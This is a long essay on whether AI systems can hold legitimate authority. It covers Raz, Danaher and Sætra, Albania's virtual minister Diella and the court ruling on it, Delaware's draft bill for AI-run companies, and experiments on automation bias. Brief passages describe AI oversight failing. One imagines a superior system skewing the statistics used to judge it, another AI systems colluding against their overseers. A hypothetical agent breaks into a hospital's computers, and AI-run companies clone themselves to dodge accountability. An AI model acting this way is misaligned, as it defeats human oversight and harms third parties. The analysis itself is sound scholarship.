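Joseph Raz's theory of authority could explain why people should obey a machine that is better than they are at a task. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. He answers with the "service conception", which holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A directive then replaces people's own weighing of the reasons, since they would gain nothing from having an authority if they obeyed only after working everything out again.

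A referee already has a reason to apply benefit law correctly. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 appeals and the referee, working alone, in 850. They disagree in 150 cases, of which the software gets 100 right and the referee 50. A referee who insists on their own view in every disagreement will still get only 850 appeals right. They can do better than the software only if they can tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. If they can't, then on Raz's test they should follow the software.

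This argument would justify giving a machine authority even if it has no mind, but it proves less than it seems to. A thermometer detects a fever better than a parent's hand, and parents do well to rely on it, but it has no authority over them. The referee might likewise treat the software as a source of information about what the law requires. For the software to have authority over the claimant, its output would have to create a duty, such as a duty to repay money, and help her act on reasons she has. She may well have a reason to repay money she was never owed. But Raz's test applies person by person, so a claimant who knew benefit law better than the software might have no duty to obey it, whereas the law is supposed to bind everyone.

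Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Software might choose a better spouse for someone than they would, but most people would rather make that choice themselves and risk getting it wrong. Calculating a benefit payment does not require this kind of independence, but deciding how generous benefits should be might, if communities as well as individuals have reason to make some choices for themselves.

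Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account cannot explain where democratic authority comes from. People often think they should obey a law they consider foolish because their fellow citizens voted for it. A theory that bases authority only on whether obedience improves people's actions has trouble explaining this.

### Expertise and equality

David Estlund objects that knowing better does not give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know that a neighbour should stop smoking, but has no right to order them to stop. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this objection to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Even if COMPAS predicted better than judges, that alone would not entitle it to decide who goes to prison. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the program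 when sentencing, with warnings about its limits.

A defender of delegation can accept all of this. Central bankers got their power from legislatures, which can take it back, and not from knowing a lot about inflation. A legislature could appoint software in the same way. Estlund's objection therefore rules out a machine that governs merely because it is clever, but not one that an elected parliament has put in charge of a defined task.

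The argument from democratic equality goes further. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Software that applies one rule to everyone might do this better than officials who favour some people over others. But equality also concerns who has a say, and citizens who can only receive decisions are not the equals of the people who configure the software. This objection is weak against software that applies rules a parliament has debated, but much stronger against software that makes the rules.

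### Danaher's warning and Sætra's defence

In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) considers the threat that the pursuit of good results could exclude people from government. He models his argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If some people make better political decisions than others, letting them rule is tempting. Algorithms increase the temptation because they can outperform every human expert. But citizens may be unable to follow how the algorithms reach their decisions or take any part in making them, and Danaher thinks that public decisions then lose legitimacy.

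Danaher considers two responses. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions, which would give up whatever accuracy they offer. Accommodation means using them while finding ways for people to keep up, perhaps even by enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either will succeed without endangering other things people value in public decision-making.

The political theorist Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, is more hopeful. He imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it far outperforms human experts, but nobody can discover how it reasons. Sætra argues for using such a box from three premises:

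1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, which then serve to evaluate policies.
2. Society should adopt the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

Sætra assumes the third premise without claiming that it was true in 2020. He then answers objections about participation, legitimacy, morality, transparency and responsibility. He observes that few citizens take part in making policy today, and that a politics that dealt only with basic values might be easier to join. He notes that politicians already rely on economists whose calculations they cannot follow. He also argues that barring computers from all decisions that affect people's wellbeing would rule out automatic brakes in cars.

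According to Sætra, Danaher responds to such comparisons by arguing that existing faults are no reason to accept worse ones. Sætra replies that he is describing a system that might be better than the present one, not an ideal one. Both could be right, since a government might produce better policies while its citizens understood it less.

The weakest part of Sætra's argument is the division between values, which people would choose, and means, which the machine would choose. In the bail study, the same algorithm could be used to cut crime substantially or to jail far fewer people, and choosing between these is a moral decision about how to treat defendants and victims. A legislature could make that decision in advance, but a machine that wrote policy for a whole country would face thousands of smaller ones like it, and nobody could list them all beforehand. Sætra also accepts that technical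 questions are political, which makes the division hard to maintain. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects more generally to treating ethics as satisfying as many preferences as possible, an outlook he finds common among computer scientists and economists.

To judge less extreme cases, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what those with algorithmic power use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results address only the first question. Lazar also argues that legitimate power has to be public, meaning that reasonably competent citizens can tell whether its holders are using it properly and are entitled to it. The people in charge therefore owe the whole community an explanation, even if no individual has complained. For Nevada's tool, they would need to explain why the agency chose it, who may change it and how often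 it is wrong, which would matter more than an account of every calculation inside the model.

### When the machine is far more able

All these safeguards depend on people being able to tell whether the machine is doing well. Rost, writing in April 2026, asks what happens if they can't. He imagines a system far more capable than any person or institution, with authority over one defined area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend it and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job.

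Rost tests this arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience, and finds deep problems on four of them. He thinks better institutions might solve two of these problems, the tendency of the system's scope to grow and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two seem to him to need new political theory. Citizens could not judge reasons that no human mind can follow, and they would depend on the goodwill of a system they could not effectively challenge. Republican philosophers regard such dependence as a form of domination even if the system never abuses its position.

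Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools might remove, from incomprehensibility, which would remain even if people could inspect every step. Nevada's tool is at most opaque, because a referee with enough time can read the file and the law. An incomprehensible system would undermine Raz's test, since people could no longer check its record independently. It might influence the statistics people use to judge it.

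In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for the failure of another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see the inflation rate and replace the governor. Rost argues that with a vastly superior machine these checks would fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the machine does. Adding human supervisors would not help much if none of them could understand its decisions.

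Supervising results still makes sense as long as people can measure them and agree on what counts as good. People who could never beat a chess program can see who won, and voters can tell whether hospital queues are getting shorter without knowing how the machine shortened them. Supervision makes much less sense for a foreign policy whose effects might take 30 years to appear. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, and having several systems check one another. These checks would work only if the systems did not share the same faults or cooperate against their overseers.

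One could object that Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions, since a system that nobody can understand will fail any test that requires understanding. He replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that it is useful to know which failures better design could fix. The objection still has some force against his more pessimistic claims, because it is uncertain how much of a superior machine's reasoning would be impossible to explain. A brilliant mathematician, for example, can often explain a proof to people who could never have found it.

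### Limits that defenders of delegation accept

Sætra wants people to decide democratically what kind of society the machine should aim for, and he wants a human council to supervise the machine. He suggests that the council or the machine's producers could answer for what it does. This brings him quite close to those who insist that a named person answer for each decision, though his council would answer only for the system as a whole. Sætra admits that few people today could do the council's work, and he makes educating people for it a condition of the scheme.

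He also accepts that real AI, unlike his magical box, has makers, most of whom want to profit. Giving power to their product gives some power to them, so someone must watch for bias and for values the designers have built in, deliberately or not.

Sætra's last condition is a backup that lets people step in during a crisis, or scale back the use of AI if they change their minds. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many models that had learned from normal behaviour stopped working well because people no longer behaved normally. A backup requires officials who can still do the work, and they may lose the skill if the machine does it for years.

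## How states and courts have treated AI so far

Albania has come closest to testing whether a state would treat a machine as a political actor. Its government gave an AI system the title of minister, reasoning, as defenders of delegation often do, that software cannot take bribes. Politicians argued for a year about whether the title meant anything, and in October 2026 the Constitutional Court more or less answered that it did not.

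### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, Albania's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and gradually take over decisions on public tenders, which he promised would become completely free of corruption. Albania has had many procurement scandals. Rama wants the country to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles.

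President Bajram Begaj formalized the plan in two decrees. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for creating and running a virtual minister for AI called Diella. Decree 333, three days later, appointed the cabinet and included a similar provision. Neither provision gave Diella any powers.

Much of what the public then saw was for show. The government showed parliament a video in which an avatar in traditional dress gave a speech, and opposition deputies protested loudly. In October Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, which would take notes for and brief each of his party's 83 members of parliament. The system's known work was still mostly clerical, such as helping people get official documents.

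In December 2025 the head of the state agency that had built Diella was put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation of the agency's managers does not show that the government designed Diella for that purpose, but the people who run the software can still be corrupt.

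Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two sentences. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law, and bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers. Under the constitution, a minister must be eligible for election to parliament, which means being an adult citizen.

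The judges considered the case on 26 May 2026 and announced their decision on 8 October. A majority rejected the request because the case did not fit any of the three kinds of dispute that might have allowed the court to hear it. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the announcement in full.

| What the constitution lets the court review | Why the case did not qualify |
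|---|---|
| Whether general legal rules made by public bodies are constitutional | The sentences could affect Rama individually, but they set no general rule and created no new powers or structures |
| Disputes between branches of government over their powers | The deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly harm them |
| Whether the holder of a constitutional office, such as a minister, was eligible and properly appointed | Whatever words the decrees used, there was no actual office-holder to examine |

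Before going through these grounds, the court noted that it had never dealt with AI. It also set out the general principle that using AI cannot change who exercises public powers, or who is responsible and accountable for them. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The judges derived this from the rule of law, without citing any special law on AI.

The deputies therefore lost the case, although the court accepted much of their argument. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports, but only because they do so little. If Begaj had given Diella the power to sign contracts instead of an empty title, the court could probably have reviewed the decree as a general rule and might well have struck it down.

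The court did not decide whether Begaj was entitled to include the sentences at all. It also did not say outright that a machine could never be a minister, although it is hard to see how one could meet the constitution's conditions. Probably the most important question it left open is how far officials may rely on Diella. A procurement officer who signed whatever the software recommended would seem to satisfy the court's principle, because no power would formally have passed to the software. A company that lost a tender this way might be able to get an ordinary court to examine what the officer actually did.

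### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

The US state of Delaware is considering letting an AI agent manage a company that can own property, make contracts and go to court. This is almost the reverse of what Albania did, because the agent would have no public title.

The idea is older than today's AI agents. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a loophole that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern found in American company law. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves. If the law allows a company without members, the program now controls a legal person. John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, similarly argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes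 testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Businesses are already trying something similar. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff.

Delaware matters because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there. In 2025 its legislators asked the state's AI commission to design a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which firms can test a product with some rules suspended. Delaware News quotes State Senator Stephanie Hansen, who hoped the trial would put Delaware ahead of other states. By June 2026 lawyers had produced a 36-page draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). In mid-November, according to Quinn, nobody had yet introduced it. It would work like this:

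1. A Delaware business applies to test an AI agent. It describes the risks, lists the laws from which it wants an exemption, and swears that it can shut the agent down.
2. A committee led by the secretary of state decides. It cannot suspend a rule if the agency that enforces the rule objects.
3. The business forms an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), becomes its only member, which roughly means its owner, and puts in enough cash to meet a minimum that the secretary of state sets.
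4. The owner appoints an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the company without routine human supervision and must document everything it does in a signed record.
5. The test ends after at most 24 months, or earlier if the secretary of state orders the company to dissolve.

The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. During the trial, it could deal only with other organisations, not individual consumers, and would have to tell those organisations beforehand about the trial and the limits on its owner's liability.

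Under this draft, the AIC would be the legal person, and the agent would be something like its manager, but with no salary, contract or right to complain. The agent would own nothing, and only the owner could sue in the AIC's name. The owner could also retrain the agent, replace it or dissolve the company at any time. Salib and Goldstein want property and contracts to protect an AI system from the people who control it, and this draft offers no such protection.

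The agent would still have real authority over the company's daily business. The owner could not use the operating agreement to reserve management for a human. If the agent stopped working, the owner would have to step in and, within 30 days, appoint another agent. The owner could set the company's purpose and read all its records, but an owner who no longer trusted any AI manager would have to close the company.

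The draft's section on AICs would let a person own one, but only "entities" could take part in the trial, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. Every AIC in the trial would therefore belong to another company. That company would have to name a contact person for the committee and a representative to receive legal papers, but neither would have to understand the agent or answer for its decisions.

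### Who would pay

Under the draft bill, courts would presume that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its abilities and training, that it intended its acts, and that it intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen. A claimant would not have to prove what, if anything, went on inside the model. This neatly avoids one part of the responsibility gap, because the AIC could not escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions.

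It is less clear who would pay once a court had found the AIC liable.

| Situation | Who would be liable |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks a contract or harms someone, and the AIC had enough capital | The AIC |
| The same, but the AIC had too little capital | The AIC, and possibly the owner under ordinary legal rules on agency |
| The owner used the AIC for fraud or to break the law wilfully | The owner as well |
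| The owner let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose | The owner as well |

Suppose an AIC that maintains software for businesses has $400,000. Its agent breaks into a hospital's computers to look for a file it needs and does $5 million of damage. The hospital never dealt with the AIC, so it never received a warning or agreed to any limit. The AIC is liable but cannot pay in full. The owner did not plan the break-in and had no reason to expect it, so none of the exceptions clearly applies.

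One section of the text protects the owner from the AIC's debts, but another obliges the owner to keep adding money until the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty. If a court applied the second section literally, the owner might have to contribute most of the $5 million, and the first section would offer little protection. The drafters presumably did not intend this result, but they have not ruled it out. If the first section prevailed, the hospital would share $400,000 with any other creditors.

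James Comer, the Kentucky Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, objected to this part of the plan in a letter to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he warned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's role in the plan, and said his inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI. Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, also thought that the protection looked too generous and that nobody had justified it properly.

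Supporters answer that limited liability is nothing new. The lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC is "like any limited liability company" in this respect, and that the protection is what would attract firms to the trial. The comparison holds for owners but not for managers. A human manager who breaks into a hospital's computers is personally liable and may go to prison, even if they did it for the company. An AI manager has no money and cannot be deterred by prison, so the victim has one fewer defendant to sue, and the company has one fewer person with a personal reason to refuse.

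The people supervising the trial would not face much scrutiny either. Courts could not review the committee's decisions, and the public would have no right to see most of the records firms submitted. The state also has a financial interest, since corporate taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the plan, wrote the public case for it with Nay, whose firm is building it.

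### Laws against AI personhood

Other states have gone the opposite way. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Three of these laws show the main approaches:

- Idaho (2022) provides that nobody may grant personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects.
- North Dakota (2023) leaves the same things out of its legal definition of a "person".
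- Utah (2024) forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or to recognise it, and does the same for land, water, plants and animals.

These lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about rivers as about AI. Utah passed its law while campaigners were seeking legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. The laws are therefore weak evidence that the states carefully considered AI and rejected it.

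A bill planned in Kentucky is more specific. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, wants to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Camuel and Comer belong to opposing parties, but both worry that people will use machines to avoid responsibility.

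Courts have mostly reached the same result by interpreting existing laws. The inventor Stephen Thaler tried to patent designs that he credited to his AI system, DABUS. An American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 both ruled against him because their countries' patent laws require an inventor to be human. The judges were interpreting the wording of statutes, so a legislature could change the outcome.

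Laws like Utah's probably would not stop an AIC. In Delaware's draft the legal person is the company, and American states normally recognise companies from other states. A Utah official who dealt with an AIC could say that they had recognised a company, not an AI system. The draft does extend the word "person" to the AI agent when it acts as manager, which might give an opponent grounds to argue otherwise. But a state that wanted to keep out companies without human managers would do better to pass a law about managers.

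### The Rights Monster and its critics

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, want that sort of law. Their paper divides legal persons into natural persons, human beings who have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons, such as companies, to which the law gives rights because this is useful. The distinction is very old. In a commentary from about 1250, Pope Innocent IV allowed monasteries to hold certain rights as fictional persons, but stressed that they had no souls and that their rights were of a different kind.

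Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad things. They think current AI's architecture makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even if today's systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially now that the leading systems work as swarms with no single enduring self.

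Juristic personhood doesn't require consciousness, so the argument here is about control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, writes that freedom from control is "what rights are for". American companies have gained many of the rights that people have, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI agent in charge of a company would in effect inherit them all. AI systems are also easier to see as people than companies are, and they can argue for themselves, so Hoel expects each right they gain to help them gain the next.

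Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, offers a mechanism for the slippery slope argument. Because law develops by analogy, lawyers for an AI system could build on what courts have already granted to companies. Delaware's draft would make the first step fairly easy, because an AIC could have any lawful purpose, for profit or not, and that might include political campaigning. The committee could refuse such an application, but the draft doesn't require it to.

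The analogy could also fail. The US Supreme Court allowed companies to spend on elections in 2010 partly on the reasoning that companies are associations of citizens. A judge could hold that this reasoning does not cover political spending that no citizen decided on. But the AIC's lawyers would reply that its owner has human shareholders.

Copying makes the problem of control worse. People already use shell companies to avoid debts, but they cannot also copy the managers. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could clone themselves to escape accountability. The draft bill sets some obstacles, since an AIC cannot own another AIC and each test needs its own application. But one model could manage a hundred AICs for different owners. If a court dissolved one, the same model would go on managing the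 other ninety-nine in the same way.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person always control an AI system, that people register AI systems, and that the systems' decisions be readable enough for a court to examine. They also propose building "qualiaphobic" AI, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that nobody wrongs a conscious being by denying it rights.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez have a good reply to part of this. AI agents already do business, and the people they harm may be unable to find out who runs them. In a Fortune commentary (2026), they argue that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Such a target would probably have helped the volunteer whom an unknown person's agent attacked over the Matplotlib code. Under the Delaware draft, every AIC would have a registration number, an address for lawsuits, some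 money and a signed record of its actions.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to, since both want registration and records that people can inspect. They disagree about whether a human must be in control, and here the reply is weak because it gives no reason why the registered company should not also have a human manager. Delaware could require one and keep every benefit that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe. It would lose the chance to learn how companies without human managers behave, which is the purpose of the trial, though one can doubt whether businesses and bystanders should bear the risk.

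Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, answer the slippery-slope argument more directly. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A legislature might require an AI-run company to hold insurance and answer lawsuits while forbidding it to fund campaigns. This is the best reply to Hoel's claim that an AI manager inherits everything a company has. How well it works in the United States depends on the courts, because companies' political rights come from the Constitution and a state legislature cannot simply remove them.

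Others deny that giving AI rights would mean losing control of it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider the hardest case, a future AI that is a natural person with a right to go on existing. They argue that American law would still allow a compulsory off-switch, since courts balance one party's rights against another's and the state can restrict a person's rights if it follows a fair procedure. The switch would have to suspend the system and store its state, because permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their legal argument is persuasive. It does not show that anyone would manage to press the switch in time, but that problem exists whether or not the AI has rights.

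Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, raise the more immediate worry that rights for machines would mostly protect the firms that own them. The Delaware draft fits this description fairly well, since the owner, not the agent, gets the protection and the profits. Some proposals go further. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that the law could let an AI system be a director, a partner or even a member of a firm, but only if it creates more value in that role than it would as a tool. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June 2026.

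### AI candidates

Several people have put AI forward for elected office, and in each case a human would have held the office. In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, Japan, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI shape the city's policies. He came third with about 4,000 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would collect residents' opinions and turn them into policies. Endacott would have sat in Parliament and voted as the system directed. He received 179 votes.

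In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make all the decisions and to carry them out himself. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified voter, which a chatbot is not. Miller was a qualified voter, so his name stayed on the ballot. He lost heavily in the primary.

If Miller had won, he would have held all the mayor's powers and could have ignored VIC whenever he liked. Voters could not have enforced his promise, just as they cannot enforce other campaign promises. But he could also have kept it, and election law would have barely covered a mayor who did whatever a chatbot recommended. Officials checked who was legally the candidate, but nobody was responsible for checking whether Miller or VIC would make the decisions.

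### Titles without authority

The states and courts discussed here do not treat AI as a political actor in its own right. Politicians have given AI systems titles when doing so brought them publicity. Delaware may let an AI system manage a company that has legal capacity, but an owner would keep the profits and could replace the system. None of these states has given an AI system public authority of its own, and the Albanian court ruled that public authority cannot be acquired through a tool.

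There are only a few cases, and most come from politicians and businesses with something to gain from the attention. They also concern formal status, which can be a poor guide to influence. Diella had no powers despite its seat in the cabinet, while Nevada's appeals tool, which has no title, drafts rulings that decide whether people can pay their rent. A court can easily establish that the referee, not the software, has the authority to sign those rulings, but whether the referee uses that authority depends on how people behave when they already have a machine's answer.

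## Whether human oversight of automated decisions works

European and British law rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. In experiments, people catch some of them, but they also accept wrong advice they could have caught and reject a lot of correct advice. Human review can therefore add more errors than it removes, particularly if the machine is rarely wrong.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly serious way, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract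 or consent, it must have someone who can step in, listen to the person and reconsider the result.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. A company that sells credit scores can say that it makes no decisions, and the bank that buys them can say that a clerk does. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA would only outline its method. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges reasoned that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final act counted as the decision, companies could easily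 get round Article 22.

A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore fit one of the exceptions itself. The court looked at how the bank used the score rather than who signed the refusal. Someone could make the same argument against a European benefits office whose referees sign nearly every draft. It might fail, because a referee who has held a hearing knows more about the claimant than a bank clerk with a score knows about an applicant. The EU has considered weakening Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise draft among member states left that proposal out.

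The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14, the provider that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

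*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the provider of an AI system and the employer of the person overseeing it. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the employer decides how many cases an overseer must review each day.

None of these duties applies to benefits offices yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems they already use by then.

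Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them put their case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

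These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". According to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, this means someone must take an active and genuine part in the decision, be able to influence it before it takes effect, and have the authority to change it. Nevada's referees would probably meet this test, so a British claimant in the same position could not rely on the safeguards, although she could still appeal in the ordinary way. Referees who had the same authority but never read the drafts would fail the test.

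An outsider may find it hard to tell these two offices apart. In May 2026 Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reported evidence that organisations were applying "meaningful involvement" inconsistently. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises firms to watch for further legislation defining the term. European and British rules both require a person who can reject the machine's answer, but they do not require anyone to measure how often that person rejects wrong answers.

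### How people respond to wrong advice

The effect of wrong advice varies widely between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

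| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did badly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are weak evidence of how often hospitals make such mistakes, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

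*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Many of the 560 assessments involved no wrong advice from the AI, so the rate was higher among those that did. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

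Having an estimate of their own probably protected the experts, although the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Nevada's procedure has this problem, because a referee can approve a draft just by signing it but has to rewrite it to disagree.

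*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the software do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice. A fluent explanation may show only that the software is good at writing explanations.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because the machine does not mention it. That is a serious risk for a referee, since a draft that omits an important document may look complete.

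### Overseers and discrimination

Legislators often hope that human overseers will stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first asked 528 people to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a small loan to pay back, then used the results to train models that predicted how well someone would do.

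They then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who acted as employers or lenders. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and could earn a little more by choosing well. One group chose without AI, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told everyone in the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

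Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair model, while the generic model led its users to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the professionals still picked up the model's bias while ignoring much of its useful advice.

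The professionals had only a few euros at stake and no real applicants to face, so an actual employer might behave differently. But interviews with 13 of them gave little reason to expect employers to do better. The interviewees said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

### Whether people and machines do better together

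Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual results vary.

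On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). It did worse still when the AI was better than the people (−0.54), but it beat both when the people were better than the AI (0.46). One of the experiments they discuss used the same design for several tasks, and two of these show the contrast well:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
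| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews are presumably also bad at noticing when the AI misjudges a review.

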